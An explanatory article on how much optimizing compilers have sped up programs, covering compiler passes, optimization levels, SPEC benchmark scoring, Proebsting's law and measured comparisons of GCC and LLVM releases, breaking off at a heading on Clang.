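# How much optimizing compilers have sped up programs, and what that says about software that improves software

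## What an optimizing compiler does and how its gains are counted

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text that programmers write in a language such as C or Fortran, into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. An optimizing compiler also rewrites the program to run faster without changing what it computes. Two of the best known, GCC and LLVM, are open-source projects with long histories of releases.

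Researchers have worked on compiler optimization since the 1950s, but it is hard to say how much faster their work has made programs. In 1998, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting claimed that compiler advances double the speed of programs only once every 18 years. Testing a claim like that requires some understanding of what a compiler does to a program, and a way to measure the gain that gives the same result no matter who uses it.

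### Passes

A compiler translates a program in stages, which Collberg (2009) draws as a chain in *Optimization*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Arizona. The early stages split the source text into words, work out its grammatical structure as a tree and check that the tree makes sense. The compiler then turns the tree into an intermediate representation, a simplified code that isn't specific to any processor, and does most of its optimizing on that code. Finally, a code generator writes the machine instructions.

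The compiler can still improve the code after that. In Collberg's example, a naive code generator produces five instructions for the statement A := A + 1 because it loads the address of A twice, once for reading and once for writing. A "peephole" optimizer, which examines a few neighboring instructions at a time, deletes the second load and leaves four.

The optimizer is a long sequence of passes, each of which goes over some part of the program. LLVM's documentation divides them into analysis passes, which collect facts, and transform passes, which use those facts to change the code. One analysis pass works out whether two pointers could refer to the same place in memory. Passes also differ in how much code they cover. Local optimization stays inside a basic block, a straight run of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle. "Global" optimization, despite the name, covers a single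 procedure, and interprocedural optimization follows calls from one procedure to the next. When Collberg wrote, all compilers did local optimization and only a few did interprocedural optimization.

Much of the benefit comes from one pass creating opportunities for another. In one of Collberg's examples, a program sets X to 7 and prints Power(X, 2), where Power is a function that multiplies in a loop. The compiler copies the function's body into the caller, replaces X with 7, unrolls the loop (which runs only once) and does the arithmetic, leaving only an instruction to print 49. Because passes depend on one another, their order matters, and no order is best for every program. Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, describe this "phase ordering" problem as a search for a sequence that gives good results most of the time without taking too long to run.

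### One loop, before and after

Suppose a program adds up the volumes of *n* boxes that all have the same base but different depths. In C it might look like this:

```c
static int volume(int area, int depth) {
    return area * depth;
}

void add_volumes(long *total, const int *depth, int n,
                 int width, int length) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        *total = *total + volume(width * length, depth[i]);
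}
```

The expression `*total` means the number stored at the memory address `total`. For every box, a literal translation reads that number from memory, multiplies width by length, calls `volume`, adds the result and writes the sum back.

**Moving a constant calculation out of the loop.** Width and length never change while the loop runs, so their product needs working out only once:

```c
    int area = width * length;
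    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        *total = *total + volume(area, depth[i]);
```

Compiler writers call this loop-invariant code motion. Collberg's notes apply it to three nested loops of 100 steps each, where the innermost statement computes (I\*J)\*K. Moving I\*J out of the innermost loop cuts that multiplication from a million executions to ten thousand. Compilers do not always manage it. Godbolt (2025), in *Loop-Invariant Code Motion*, gave two compilers a loop that looked up the same range of characters on every pass. Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, moved the lookup outside the loop, but GCC made the lookup call twice per iteration.

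**Keeping a value in a register.** A register is one of the few storage slots inside the processor itself, quicker to reach than memory. The running total can stay in one until the loop ends:

```c
    int area = width * length;
    long sum = *total;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum = sum + volume(area, depth[i]);
    *total = sum;
```

Delaying the write is safe only if nothing else in the loop reads or writes the memory that holds the total. If `total` pointed into the list of depths, the delay would change the answer. The compiler can rule that out here because the total is a `long`, the depths are `int`s, and the rules of C let it assume that objects of those two types do not overlap. Godbolt's *Aliasing* (2025) shows that the compiler wrote to memory once, after the loop, when the total was a `long`, but on every iteration when the total was an `int` and the source was otherwise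 nearly identical.

**Inlining a function call.** The compiler replaces the call to `volume` with the body of `volume`:

```c
    int area = width * length;
    long sum = *total;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum = sum + area * depth[i];
    *total = sum;
```

When the compiler copies a function's code into its caller, the processor no longer has to jump to the function and back. The larger benefit usually comes from the further optimizations this allows. Godbolt's *Inlining* (2025) gives the example of a function that converts a letter to upper or lower case depending on a flag. Once the compiler has copied it into a caller that always sets the flag to upper case, it removes the lower-case code from that copy. However, each copy takes up space, and too many can crowd the processor's instruction cache, the small, fast memory that holds the code it is running.

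For 1,000 boxes, the literal version does 2,000 multiplications and 1,000 calls, and it reads and writes the total 1,000 times each. The final version does 1,001 multiplications, no calls, one read and one write. These counts don't give the saving in seconds. A processor may overlap a multiplication with a memory access, or fetch the total quickly from a cache, so the only way to learn how much time an optimization saves is to run the program and time it.

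### Optimization levels

Nobody wants to choose among hundreds of passes by hand, so compilers bundle them into levels. GCC's *Options That Control Optimization* describes the usual ladder. At -O0, the default, most passes do not run at all. The -O1 level turns on those that do not take much compiling time, among them the movement of constant calculations and of memory writes out of loops. At -O2 GCC adds nearly everything that does not trade program size for speed, and starts to consider every function for inlining. The top level, -O3, brings in further and more aggressive rearrangements of loops. (There is also -Ofast, which permits changes that are not valid for every standard-compliant program. A gain that may alter the results is a different kind of gain.)

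Two features of the ladder make it harder to measure compilers. The first is that GCC's developers designed -O0 for debugging, so that a programmer can halt the program between any two statements, assign a new value to a variable and carry on. This rules out optimizations like those in the box example, such as holding a total in a register while the copy in memory goes out of date. Code at -O0 is therefore slower than it would be if speed were even a minor aim.

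The other is that an optimization level can keep its name while the optimizations it includes change. An older GCC manual states that -O2 performs no function inlining, but -O2 now does. GCC's *Optimization Levels* warns that the set of optimizations at each level varies between releases, and sometimes between target machines.

### SPEC CPU and the averaging of ratios

A compiler may speed up some programs much more than others, so testers run a collection of them. The standard collection is SPEC CPU, from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a non-profit whose members include computer makers and universities. The first version dates from 1989. The latest, which SPEC (2026) released on May 5, 2026, contains 52 benchmarks from 38 applications, including a chess engine, a Python interpreter and a model of the sun's magnetic field. It also includes two compilers, GCC and LLVM, as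 programs to compile and time. The release added a reporting category for results from open-source compilers.

SPEC distributes the benchmarks as source code, so whoever runs them has to compile them first. The rules allow a "base" result, with a fairly simple build, and a "peak" result, with more elaborate tuning. The tools also check each program's output. To explain why, SPEC gives the example of a benchmark that runs a loop a billion times and prints nothing. A compiler is allowed to delete that loop, and would then appear a billion times faster than one that keeps it.

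Each benchmark's score is a ratio: the time on a fixed reference machine divided by the time on the machine under test. In SPEC's own example, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds over a program that plays Othello and the test machine took 2,956, for a score of 12.70. The overall figure for a suite is the geometric mean of its ratios, the *n*th root of their product:

geometric mean = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

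The geometric mean is a better way to average speedup ratios than the ordinary average, which can make each of two compilers look faster than the other. If a new compiler makes one program run twice as fast and another half as fast, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their ordinary average is 1.25, which looks like a 25% gain. Measuring the old compiler against the new one gives ratios of 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommended it for this sort of normalized result. It is also convenient for tracking compilers over decades, because the gain from release 1 to release 2, multiplied by the gain from release 2 to release 3, equals the gain from release 1 to release 3.

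Smith (1988) sharply criticized the recommendation in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, granting that the geometric mean is consistent but calling it "consistently wrong" because it does not follow the total time a computer spends working. In Smith's example, one computer needs 1 second for a first program and 1,000 for a second, while another needs 10 and 100. Their geometric means are identical, but the first computer takes 1,001 seconds to finish both programs and the second takes 110. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, works through a case with the same 9.1-fold gap and notes that the two machines would take equal total time only if the first program ran 100 times as often as the second.

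Smith is right about anyone who has a known workload and wants to know when it will finish. But the question about compilers is by what factor a typical program speeds up, so it makes sense to count each program equally, however long it runs. The choice of mean still affects the result. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, timed nine floating-point programs from SPEC's 1995 suite without optimization and compared them with the manufacturer's best optimized results. Most ran 3.5 to 9 times as fast with optimization, but two ran about 17 times as fast, which pulls the arithmetic mean up to 8.1. The geometric mean is 6.9.

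### The quantity to be measured

SPEC says that a SPEC CPU score depends, by design, on the processor, the memory and the compiler together. Published scores have risen for decades, but the scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from compilers. Scores from different suites also can't be joined into one series, since SPEC offers no formula for converting scores on the 2017 suite into scores on the 2026 one.

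The quantity at issue is narrower: the change in speed of a fixed program on a fixed machine that is due to the compiler alone. Its unit is the speedup ratio R, the old running time divided by the new one. (A program that takes 20% less time has R = 1/0.8 = 1.25, so "20% less time" and "20% faster" are different claims.) If R built up over t years at a steady annual rate g, then (1 + g)^t = R, and solving for g gives

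annual rate = R^(1/t) − 1

The doubling time is the number of years D for which (1 + g)^D = 2. Taking logarithms gives

doubling time = t · ln 2 / ln R

Proebsting assumed that 36 years of compiler research had sped programs up by a factor of 4. That is two doublings, so the doubling time is 36/2 = 18 years. The annual rate is 4^(1/36) − 1, or 3.9%, which people usually round to 4%.

It helps to have a feel for how the scale behaves when gains are small. For a period of ten years:

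| Speedup ratio over ten years | Annual rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.5% | 142 years |
| 1.10 | 1.0% | 73 years |
| 1.20 | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 1.50 | 4.1% | 17 years |
| 2.00 | 7.2% | 10 years |

At the top of the table, a five-point difference in the measured speedup halves the doubling time. The formulas also use only the measurements from the start and end of the period. A compiler that gained 20% in its first year and nothing in the next nine therefore has the same 38-year doubling time as one that gained 20% steadily over all ten.

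There are two ways to measure R. An on/off test compares programs compiled with and without optimization, keeping the compiler release, the programs and the machine the same. A release comparison compares different releases of the compiler, keeping the programs, the machine and usually the optimization level the same.

Scott's measurements follow the on/off design, which is quick to run but needs an outside assumption about t, the number of years it took to build up the difference. Lopes and Regehr reject this design as a test of Proebsting's claim, arguing that "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. They prefer to compare releases, which is easy across a few years but hard across many, because every compiler in the series has to support the same machine and the same programs. For example, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, was meant to compare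 LLVM 1.0 with LLVM 11, but version 1.0 crashed on one of the source files, so the comparison starts from version 2.7, released in 2010.

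## Proebsting's law and the test with optimization on and off

Proebsting published the claim in 1998 on a web page at Microsoft Research, under the title "Compiler Advances Double Computing Power Every 18 Years." The blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* reproduces the three-paragraph text. The title plays on Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles at a regular interval, often given as 18 months.

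He also compared annual rates. Hardware was getting about 60% faster every year, while compiler optimization was adding only 4%. To illustrate the gap, Scott later wrote that a program compiled with a 25-year-old compiler would run about 2.5 times slower than one compiled with a new compiler, while a program on a 25-year-old computer would run almost 80,000 times slower than on a new one. Proebsting concluded that compiler optimization work makes only marginal contributions, and that researchers might do better to work on programmer productivity.

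Proebsting was teasing his own field. He called the claim "depressing" and ended a very short proof of it with "QED." The person who proposed a similar law about programmer productivity, which the same blog post reproduces, described Proebsting's law as meant to provoke rather than predict. Lopes and Regehr remark that the joke was funnier when hardware was still speeding up quickly. Still, Proebsting's page describes an experiment that anyone with a compiler can run, and the result could have shown that he was wrong.

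### Two assumed numbers

The test is to compile any set of benchmarks with a state-of-the-art compiler, once with optimization on and once with it off, and compare the running times. Proebsting held that the ratio of the two times represents everything compiler optimization has ever contributed to the speed of those programs. This assumes that switching optimization off returns the compiler to its state before any research on optimization.

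To turn the ratio into a rate, Proebsting assumed that the ratio was 4 for typical real-world applications and that the research had taken 36 years. According to Scott, he chose these numbers to produce a doubling time of 18 years, so that the law would match Moore's 18 months with years in place of months.

Other guesses would have given other laws. The table applies the doubling-time formula to a range of ratios and periods.

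| Speedup ratio from optimization | 30 years of research | 36 years | 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 years | 36 years | 45 years |
| 3 | 19 years | 23 years | 28 years |
| 4 | 15 years | **18 years** | 23 years |
| 6 | 12 years | 14 years | 17 years |
| 8 | 10 years | 12 years | 15 years |

The doubling time is the number of years divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Over 36 years, a ratio of 4 gives a doubling time of 18 years, and cutting that to 9 would take a ratio of 16. The start date therefore matters more than it may seem. Moving it back nine years, from 36 years ago to 45, lengthens the doubling time by about as much as lowering the ratio from 4 to 3.

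The comparison with hardware doesn't depend on such details. If compilers had doubled the speed of programs every 18 months for 36 years, optimization would make programs about 17 million times faster, which is far more than anyone sees when timing a program with optimization on and off. A rough guess at the ratio of optimized to unoptimized speed is therefore enough to show that compilers improved far more slowly than hardware. But someone had to measure the ratio to tell a doubling time of 18 years from one of 12 or 28.

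### Scott's measurements

Kevin Scott, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, ran the experiment on a Digital Personal Workstation 600au with a 600 MHz Alpha 21164 processor and 320 megabytes of memory. The programs came from SPEC's 1995 suite. Eight were integer programs, such as a Go player, a Perl interpreter and the GCC compiler, which work mostly with whole numbers and text. The other nine were floating-point programs, which do scientific calculations on numbers with fractional parts.

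Scott measured only the unoptimized programs himself. He compiled the integer programs at -O0 with the manufacturer's own C compiler and the floating-point programs at -O0 with GNU Fortran, then averaged three consecutive runs on an otherwise idle machine. For the optimized programs, he used the best scores the manufacturer had published for a nearly identical workstation. He reasoned that an optimizing compiler needs very careful settings to perform its best, and that a company selling the machine could be trusted to find them.

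Dividing the optimized SPEC score by the unoptimized one cancels the reference machine's time and leaves the speedup ratio.

| Program | Type | Optimized score | Unoptimized score | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | Integer | 19.5 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| m88ksim | Integer | 21.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| gcc | Integer | 15.6 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| compress | Integer | 16.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| li | Integer | 16.5 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
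| ijpeg | Integer | 17.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| perl | Integer | 21.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| vortex | Integer | 19.3 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| tomcatv | Floating point | 28.3 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| swim | Floating point | 36.9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| su2cor | Floating point | 10.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| hydro2d | Floating point | 9.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| mgrid | Floating point | 18.6 | 1.1 | 16.9 |
| applu | Floating point | 10.4 | 0.6 | 17.3 |
| turb3d | Floating point | 24.4 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
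| apsi | Floating point | 25.3 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| fpppp | Floating point | 51.3 | 9.7 | 5.3 |

SPEC (1997) published the manufacturer's results, in which the optimized applu took 212 seconds. Scott's score of 0.6 implies that the unoptimized version took about an hour. A score below 1 means that the program ran more slowly on the Alpha than on SPEC's reference machine, a SPARCstation 10.

The integer ratios run from 2.4 to 5.0 and average 3.3. The floating-point ratios run from 3.5 to 17.3 and average 8.1, which Scott took as confirmation that compilers speed up scientific programs more than ordinary applications. Proebsting's guess of 4 is fairly close to the median of all 17 ratios, which is 3.8, and to their geometric mean, which is 4.8.

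Scott then replaced the assumed 36 years with 45, reasoning that research on optimizing compilers dated back to 1955. For the integer programs, a ratio of 3.3 over 45 years gives a doubling time of 26 years, or about 2.7% a year (Scott gives 2.8%). For the floating-point programs, the arithmetic mean of 8.1 gives a doubling time of 15 years, and the geometric mean of 6.9 gives 16. Scott reports 16 years and 4.9% a year, but that rate would double speed in 14 or 15 years.

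Scott concluded that the law is "probably true" and the reality "somewhat grimmer" than Proebsting had supposed. The results for integer programs were indeed worse than the law predicts, but those for floating-point programs were slightly better. Like Proebsting, Scott did not think that a low rate made optimization worthless. He cited the computer scientist Bill Pugh's reply that nobody would turn down a speedup of 3.3.

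### How much the choices matter

Scott could reasonably have made several choices in his calculation differently. The table gives doubling times recalculated from his ratios and the manufacturer's published scores, using geometric means throughout.

| Version of the calculation | Integer programs | Floating-point programs |
|---|---|---|
| Scott's: best vendor scores, 1955 to 2000 | 26 years | 16 years |
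| Vendor's base scores in place of the best ones | 30 years | 17 years |
| Period ends in 1997 | 25 years | 15 years |
| Period starts in 1965 | 21 years | 13 years |
| Base scores, 1965 to 1997 | 21 years | 12 years |

**Peak and base scores.** The manufacturer's best scores were "peak" results, while Scott labeled his own unoptimized ones "base." The difference in labels is harmless because a build with optimization off has nothing to tune, but the amount of tuning in the optimized builds matters. Under SPEC's (1994) rules for the suite, a base result had to use the same compiler settings for every program in a given language, with no more than four optimization settings. It also couldn't use settings that make the compiler assume a property of the program without confirming it, since a program without that property might crash or give wrong answers. A peak result could use different settings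 for each program, including ones that make such assumptions.

The published integer results that Scott used, also from SPEC (1997), show an overall base score of 16.0 and a peak score of 18.4, a difference of 15%. The floating-point scores were 19.9 and 21.3, a difference of 7%. Some of the tuning was trial and error. The best build of fpppp used the manufacturer's -O2 level instead of its highest, -O5, and ran 6% faster as a result. The "peak" build of ijpeg was slightly slower than the base build.

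Peak scores raise the ratio and shorten the doubling time. They are the better measure of what compiler research has made possible, but an ordinary programmer doesn't tune the settings for each program and gets a speedup closer to the base figure, or lower. Even the manufacturer's base build of the integer programs used profile-guided optimization, which SPEC's rules allowed for both kinds of score. In this method, the compiler builds a program, records its behavior on training data and uses the record to build it again. A plain optimized build, compiled once at a standard level, would probably have had a lower ratio than the base build.

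Compiler vendors knew the SPEC benchmarks well and competed on them. SPEC required that any optimization help a wider class of programs than its own suite, but conceded that it is sometimes hard to tell legitimate optimizations that happen to suit the benchmarks from ones that target them. Optimizations that target the benchmarks would raise Scott's ratios above those of typical programs and make the estimated doubling time too short.

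Scott acknowledged that the ratio could also be too low, if a single vendor's compiler lacks some of the useful results of decades of research. He thought this risk was small because vendors want their machines to look good and have every reason to adopt the best ideas.

The floating-point ratios have a more serious problem, because they compare two different compilers. The optimized programs came from Digital's Fortran compiler, after a preprocessor called KAP had reworked their source code. The unoptimized ones came from GNU Fortran. The ratios therefore include any difference in quality between the two compilers' basic code, as well as the effect of optimization. If GNU's -O0 code was slower than Digital's would have been, the ratios are too high.

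That may help explain the 17-fold ratios for mgrid and applu, but Scott did not compile the same programs at -O0 with Digital's compiler, which would settle the question. Without those two programs, the geometric mean falls from 6.9 to 5.3, still well above the integer figure. So the finding that scientific programs gain more doesn't depend on two outliers, although some of the difference could still come from the switch of compilers.

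The manufacturer's report also lists a tenth floating-point program, wave5, which is missing from Scott's table without explanation. Including it could not have changed the result much. If its ratio lay anywhere within the range of the other nine, the geometric mean would be between 6.4 and 7.5, and the doubling time between about 15 and 17 years.

**The dates.** Scott counted 45 years, which takes the period from 1955 to 2000, but the manufacturer ran its tests in March 1997. The optimized scores can't include anything that compiler writers achieved after that year. Ending the count in 1997 shortens the doubling time by a year or so. (The unoptimized C programs came from a slightly newer release of the compiler than the optimized ones, which may have lowered the integer ratios a little.)

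The choice of start date has a larger effect, and no date is obviously right. Scott gave an alternative figure for the integer programs of 3.6% a year, close to Proebsting's 4%, by assuming that useful research began in the mid-1960s. An earlier start date lowers the annual rate because it spreads the same gain over more years.

How much a program gains from optimization also depends on the processor. *Porting GCC to the AMD64 architecture* (Hubicka, 2003) compares the effect of individual optimizations on AMD's Opteron processor and on an Alpha of the same type as Scott's. The Opteron was considerably less sensitive to instruction scheduling, in which the compiler arranges instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. This is because the Opteron can execute instructions out of order and so does some of the rearranging itself. The Opteron was also less sensitive to inlining,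 probably because of a smaller cache.

The compiler could thus speed up programs more on Scott's Alpha than on a later processor, at least through these two optimizations, which raised the ratios. An on/off ratio can therefore fall without compilers getting worse, because processors have taken over some of the optimization.

All the recalculated doubling times lie between 12 and 30 years. Even the shortest is eight times as long as the 18 months that Proebsting's hardware figure implies. Scott's test therefore supports Proebsting's point that compilers speed up programs much more slowly than hardware does, but it can't show that 18 years is more accurate than other figures in that range.

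### The meaning of "unoptimized"

The test is valid only if the unoptimized build is a fair stand-in for the output of an early compiler. Scott doubted this because, even at -O0, the manufacturer's C compiler still did peephole optimization and chose instructions by matching patterns in the tree form of the program and comparing their costs. If the earliest compilers did neither, the -O0 build already includes some of the progress the test is supposed to measure, so the ratio comes out too low and the doubling time too long.

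Scott replied that the techniques are old. A paper on peephole optimization appeared in 1965, and compiler writers had used sophisticated methods for generating code from trees since the late 1950s. Scott also replied that the rate of improvement stays low even if the count begins in the mid-1960s, when both techniques were already known.

The second reply is the better one. If -O0 code resembles the output of a good compiler from 1965, then 1965 is the right starting point, and the doubling time for integer programs is about 21 years. But even if an idea is old, early compilers may not have carried it out well. Scott mentions code generation by dynamic programming as an example of what a compiler may do even with optimization off, and he cites a 1992 paper that Proebsting co-wrote. Some of the quality of -O0 code in the late 1990s may well have come from recent work.

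Another error works in the opposite direction. GCC's -O0 code is slower than it needs to be because its developers designed that level for debugging. An on/off test counts the extra time as a saving from optimization, even though it has nothing to do with the state of compiler research. This raises the ratio and shortens the doubling time. The error probably affected the GNU Fortran builds in Scott's test and may have affected the others.

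Nobody knows the size of either error, and the result is sensitive to both. Suppose that -O0 code for the integer programs ran twice as fast as code from a 1955 compiler would have on the same machine. The true ratio would then be 6.5 instead of 3.2, and the doubling time would fall from 26 years to 17. If -O0 code was instead 1.5 times slower than the early compiler's code, the ratio would be 2.2 and the doubling time 40 years. Timing the programs more carefully would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about how -O0 code compares with the early compiler's code.

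Lopes and Regehr object that "unoptimized" has no objective meaning, and they call the on/off comparison an "obvious but wrong" way to examine the law. They discuss tracking the gap between optimized and unoptimized code over time, whereas Scott measured the gap once and treated it as the total. But both methods need a baseline that doesn't change, and compiler developers are free to change what -O0 does.

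The 2022 blog post *On Proebsting's Law* gives some direct evidence that they do change it. It lists running times at several optimization levels for three algorithms from meshoptimizer, a library for processing 3D models, compiled with two releases of LLVM about ten years apart.

| Algorithm | LLVM 2.7, -O0 / -O3 | Ratio | LLVM 11, -O0 / -O3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cache optimization | 506 / 174 ms | 2.9 | 482 / 183 ms | 2.6 |
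| Simplification | 761 / 366 ms | 2.1 | 741 / 318 ms | 2.3 |
| Index decompression | 21.3 / 5.2 ms | 4.1 | 18.9 / 4.6 ms | 4.1 |

The geometric mean of the three ratios is 2.9 for both releases. By the same kind of average, the newer release's optimized and unoptimized code were both about 7% faster, so the ratio between them stayed the same. Someone who ran the on/off test in 2010 and again ten years later would have concluded that LLVM's developers had not made these programs any faster.

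The sample is small and comes from one library that its author had already tuned by hand, and the post doesn't claim to be rigorous. But it does show that the -O0 baseline can change over time, and that over a decade it can change by as much as optimized code improves.

Lopes and Regehr also judge that Proebsting's law, at 4% a year, likely overstates the gains from compiler optimization, but they give no measurement to support this. Scott's estimate is lower than 4% for integer programs, at 2.7% a year, and higher for floating-point programs, at 4.4% by the geometric mean. The baseline is too uncertain for either figure to confirm or refute their judgment.

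Even a perfect baseline would not show when the improvement happened. Suppose compilers already made integer programs three times as fast by 1980. An increase to 3.3 times by 2000 would be a gain of 10% in 20 years, which is a doubling time of 145 years, but the average doubling time since 1955 would still be 26 years. Measuring how quickly compilers improved in a particular decade requires running compilers from the beginning and end of that decade.

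## Running old and new compiler releases on the same machine

A comparison of two releases covers a known number of years, so it doesn't require guessing when compiler research began. However, several things besides the compiler can differ between the old and new builds.

### Setting up the comparison

Comparing two compiler releases requires programs that both can compile. Old compilers can't handle newer language features, and new compilers reject some old code. For example, GCC 14 and later reject several C constructs that GCC 13 only warned about, according to *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 15*, a guide by Jambor, Hubička and colleagues from the Linux company SUSE. Benchmark suites such as SPEC's help because their source code stays fixed. Testers can also set a new compiler to follow an older version of the language.

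A program also spends time in library code, which may differ between the two builds. Arseny Kapoulkine compared LLVM 2.7 with LLVM 11 in the blog post *On Proebsting's Law*. His demonstration program relied on the C++ standard library, and he didn't want to hunt for versions that the older compiler would accept. He therefore used the two releases only for the mesh-processing code he wanted to time, and compiled the demonstration program with a modern Clang in both cases.

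Compiler settings need the same care, since they can reverse a result. Link-time optimization, for example, lets the compiler optimize across source files when it joins them into one program. In the discussion of his *GCC-4.5.0 comparison with previous releases*, Vladimir Makarov (2010), a GCC developer at Red Hat, reported that this made the benchmark wupwise 17% slower. When he also let the compiler relax the rules of floating-point arithmetic, link-time optimization made wupwise 57% faster.

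Finally, the tester has to repeat the runs, because a small gain may be noise. In a 2004 exchange on the GCC mailing list, one developer pointed out that SPEC scores typically vary by 2% to 4% with the same compiler and settings. The other called a gain of that size exciting because it was about a year's work by Proebsting's law.

### GCC from 3.2 to 4.5

For years, Makarov timed successive GCC releases on SPEC's 2000 suite. Derek Jones analyzed nine of those releases, from 3.2.3 to 4.5.0, in *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time*, a 2012 post on the blog Shape of Code. Makarov compiled 12 integer programs as 32-bit code with all nine releases. He compiled the same programs and 14 floating-point ones as 64-bit code with six releases, starting with GCC 4.0.4. He compiled everything at both -O2 and -O3.

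Jones first converted each score into a percentage change from the earliest release in the set. Averaging those changes for each release and drawing a line through the averages would have been easy, but it would have hidden how differently the programs behaved. He fitted a mixed-effects model instead, which has the form

change = a + b × release number + program offset + error

The slope b is the gain per release that all the programs share, and the program offset is how far each program lies above or below the common line. For 64-bit integer code at -O2, the slope was 1.41 percentage points per release, with a standard error of 0.30. A line through the averages had almost the same slope, 1.34, but a standard error of only 0.09. That made the trend look about three times as certain as it was.

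Jones found that the integer programs gained about 0.6% per release in 32-bit code and 1.4% in 64-bit code. There was little difference between -O2 and -O3.

Turning these figures into annual rates requires dates. GCC 4.0.4 came out in January 2007, but it was a late bug-fix release in a series that began in April 2005, and its optimizations mostly date from then. Counted from the start of each series, GCC's releases in this period were about a year apart, so the gain per release is also roughly the gain per year. The 32-bit gain adds up to 4.8% over 7.7 years, which is a doubling time of about 113 years. The 64-bit gain is 7% over five years, or 51 years to double. (With the dates of the individual releases, the second figure would be 33 years.)

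The uncertainty is large. Varying Jones's slopes by two standard errors in either direction gives about 36 to 88 years for the 64-bit code and 69 to 335 years for the 32-bit code.

Individual programs didn't improve steadily. These are the scores for three of them, where higher is faster:

| Program | GCC 3.2.3 | 3.4.6 | 4.0.4 | 4.3.1 | 4.5.0 | Ratio, 4.5.0 to 3.2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
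| gzip | 933 | 957 | 922 | 917 | 955 | 1.02 |
| vpr | 562 | 577 | 576 | 576 | 588 | 1.05 |
| gcc | 1087 | 1159 | 1135 | 1146 | 1211 | 1.11 |

Someone who upgraded from GCC 3.4.6 to 4.3.1 would have found that gzip ran 4% slower.

Makarov ran each program only once, whereas SPEC asks for the median of three runs. The 32-bit and 64-bit rates are also hard to compare because they differ in processor and in the releases they cover, as well as in the type of code. Makarov (2009), in *New GCC releases comparison and comparison of GCC4.4 and LLVM2.5 on SPEC2000*, says that he ran the 32-bit programs on a Pentium 4 and the 64-bit ones on a Core i7, although Jones writes that all the measurements came from the same computer.

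The Pentium 4 was an awkward choice. In the 2009 discussion, a GCC developer said that GCC had no instruction-scheduling description for that processor, and a reader of Jones's post complained that targeting such an old chip held back the newer releases. Jones agreed that it would be interesting to measure how well GCC used the latest processors, but said his analysis suggested a halt in the improvement of optimizations that don't depend on the processor. "Halt" is too strong for the 64-bit programs, whose slope is more than four times its standard error.

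#### The 12% outlier

One of Jones's results differs greatly from the others. Floating-point programs written in C gained 12% per release in 32-bit code, with a standard error of 5%, but 1.4% per release in 64-bit code. At the 32-bit rate, their speed would double in about eight years.

The suite has only four floating-point programs in C, so one or two of them could account for most of the slope. A single program sometimes improves far more than the rest. Belyshev (2007), in *spec2k comparison of gcc 4.1 and 4.2 on AMD K8*, found a "huge 80% win" on galgel, a Fortran program, and almost nothing but noise elsewhere. If galgel became 1.8 times as fast while the other 13 floating-point programs stayed the same, the suite's geometric mean would rise by 4%.

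A compiler setting may also have contributed to the gain. For 32-bit GCC 4.4, Makarov added an option that lowers the precision of floating-point calculations, because the benchmarks otherwise didn't produce the expected results. He warned that the option can make programs much faster, so it would explain some of the gain if the older releases ran without it. However, his warning was about a comparison between GCC and LLVM, and it isn't clear that the option also affected the comparison of GCC releases. The 12% figure is too doubtful to use as an estimate of compiler progress.

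#### Optimizations outside the levels

Jones also suggested that -O2 and -O3 might miss the important new work, since neither turns on link-time optimization. Xinliang David Li, who took part in the 2010 discussion, calculated its effect from Makarov's scores for GCC 4.5. Link-time optimization raised the overall integer score from 913 to 930, or 1.9%. Most of that gain came from one program, vortex, which improved by 17%, while five of the 12 programs became slightly slower. Adding link-time optimization to the 32-bit result would raise the total gain from about 5% to 7% and cut the doubling time to roughly 80 years.

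### LLVM from 2.7 to 11

Kapoulkine's comparison covers a longer period, from April 2010 to the second half of 2020. He compiled his meshoptimizer library, about 8,500 lines of code, with a compiler release from each end of that period and ran its algorithms on a standard test model of a dragon. A speedup of 4% a year would have made the library about 1.5 times as fast.

At -O2, ten of the 12 algorithms Kapoulkine timed ran faster with LLVM 11. The largest gain was in a quick method for simplifying a model, which dropped from 61 to 45 milliseconds. The algorithm that divides a model into small clusters slowed from 519 to 545 milliseconds, and Kapoulkine says the slowdowns were consistent and not measurement error. The geometric mean of the 12 speedup ratios is 1.13, which gives a doubling time of about 60 years.

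Some of that gain depends on the optimization level. When he reran the three most improved algorithms at -O3, the gap narrowed because LLVM 2.7 did better at that level. Using the -O3 times for those three lowers the mean ratio to 1.11 and lengthens the doubling time to 72 years.

Kapoulkine also timed five routines that he had written with SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Four were simple filters, which gained only 2% to 8%. The fifth, a more complicated decoder, gained 30% at -O2, but only about 10% against LLVM 2.7's -O3 build. LLVM 11 can also speed up ordinary code by turning loops into SIMD code, which LLVM 2.7 couldn't do. But when Kapoulkine gave Clang 11 plain versions of the four filters, it failed to convert any of them.

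He concluded that most code ran 10% to 20% faster, and suggested rewording Proebsting's law to say that compilers double computing power every 50 years, "And The Interval Keeps Growing." The 50-year figure is a fair reading of his data, but a test of only two releases can't show whether progress was slowing down.

The main weakness of this comparison is that Kapoulkine had already tuned the code by hand. He may have made some of the optimizations that a better compiler would otherwise have made, so carelessly written code might have gained more from the upgrade.

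### Clang from 8 to 20

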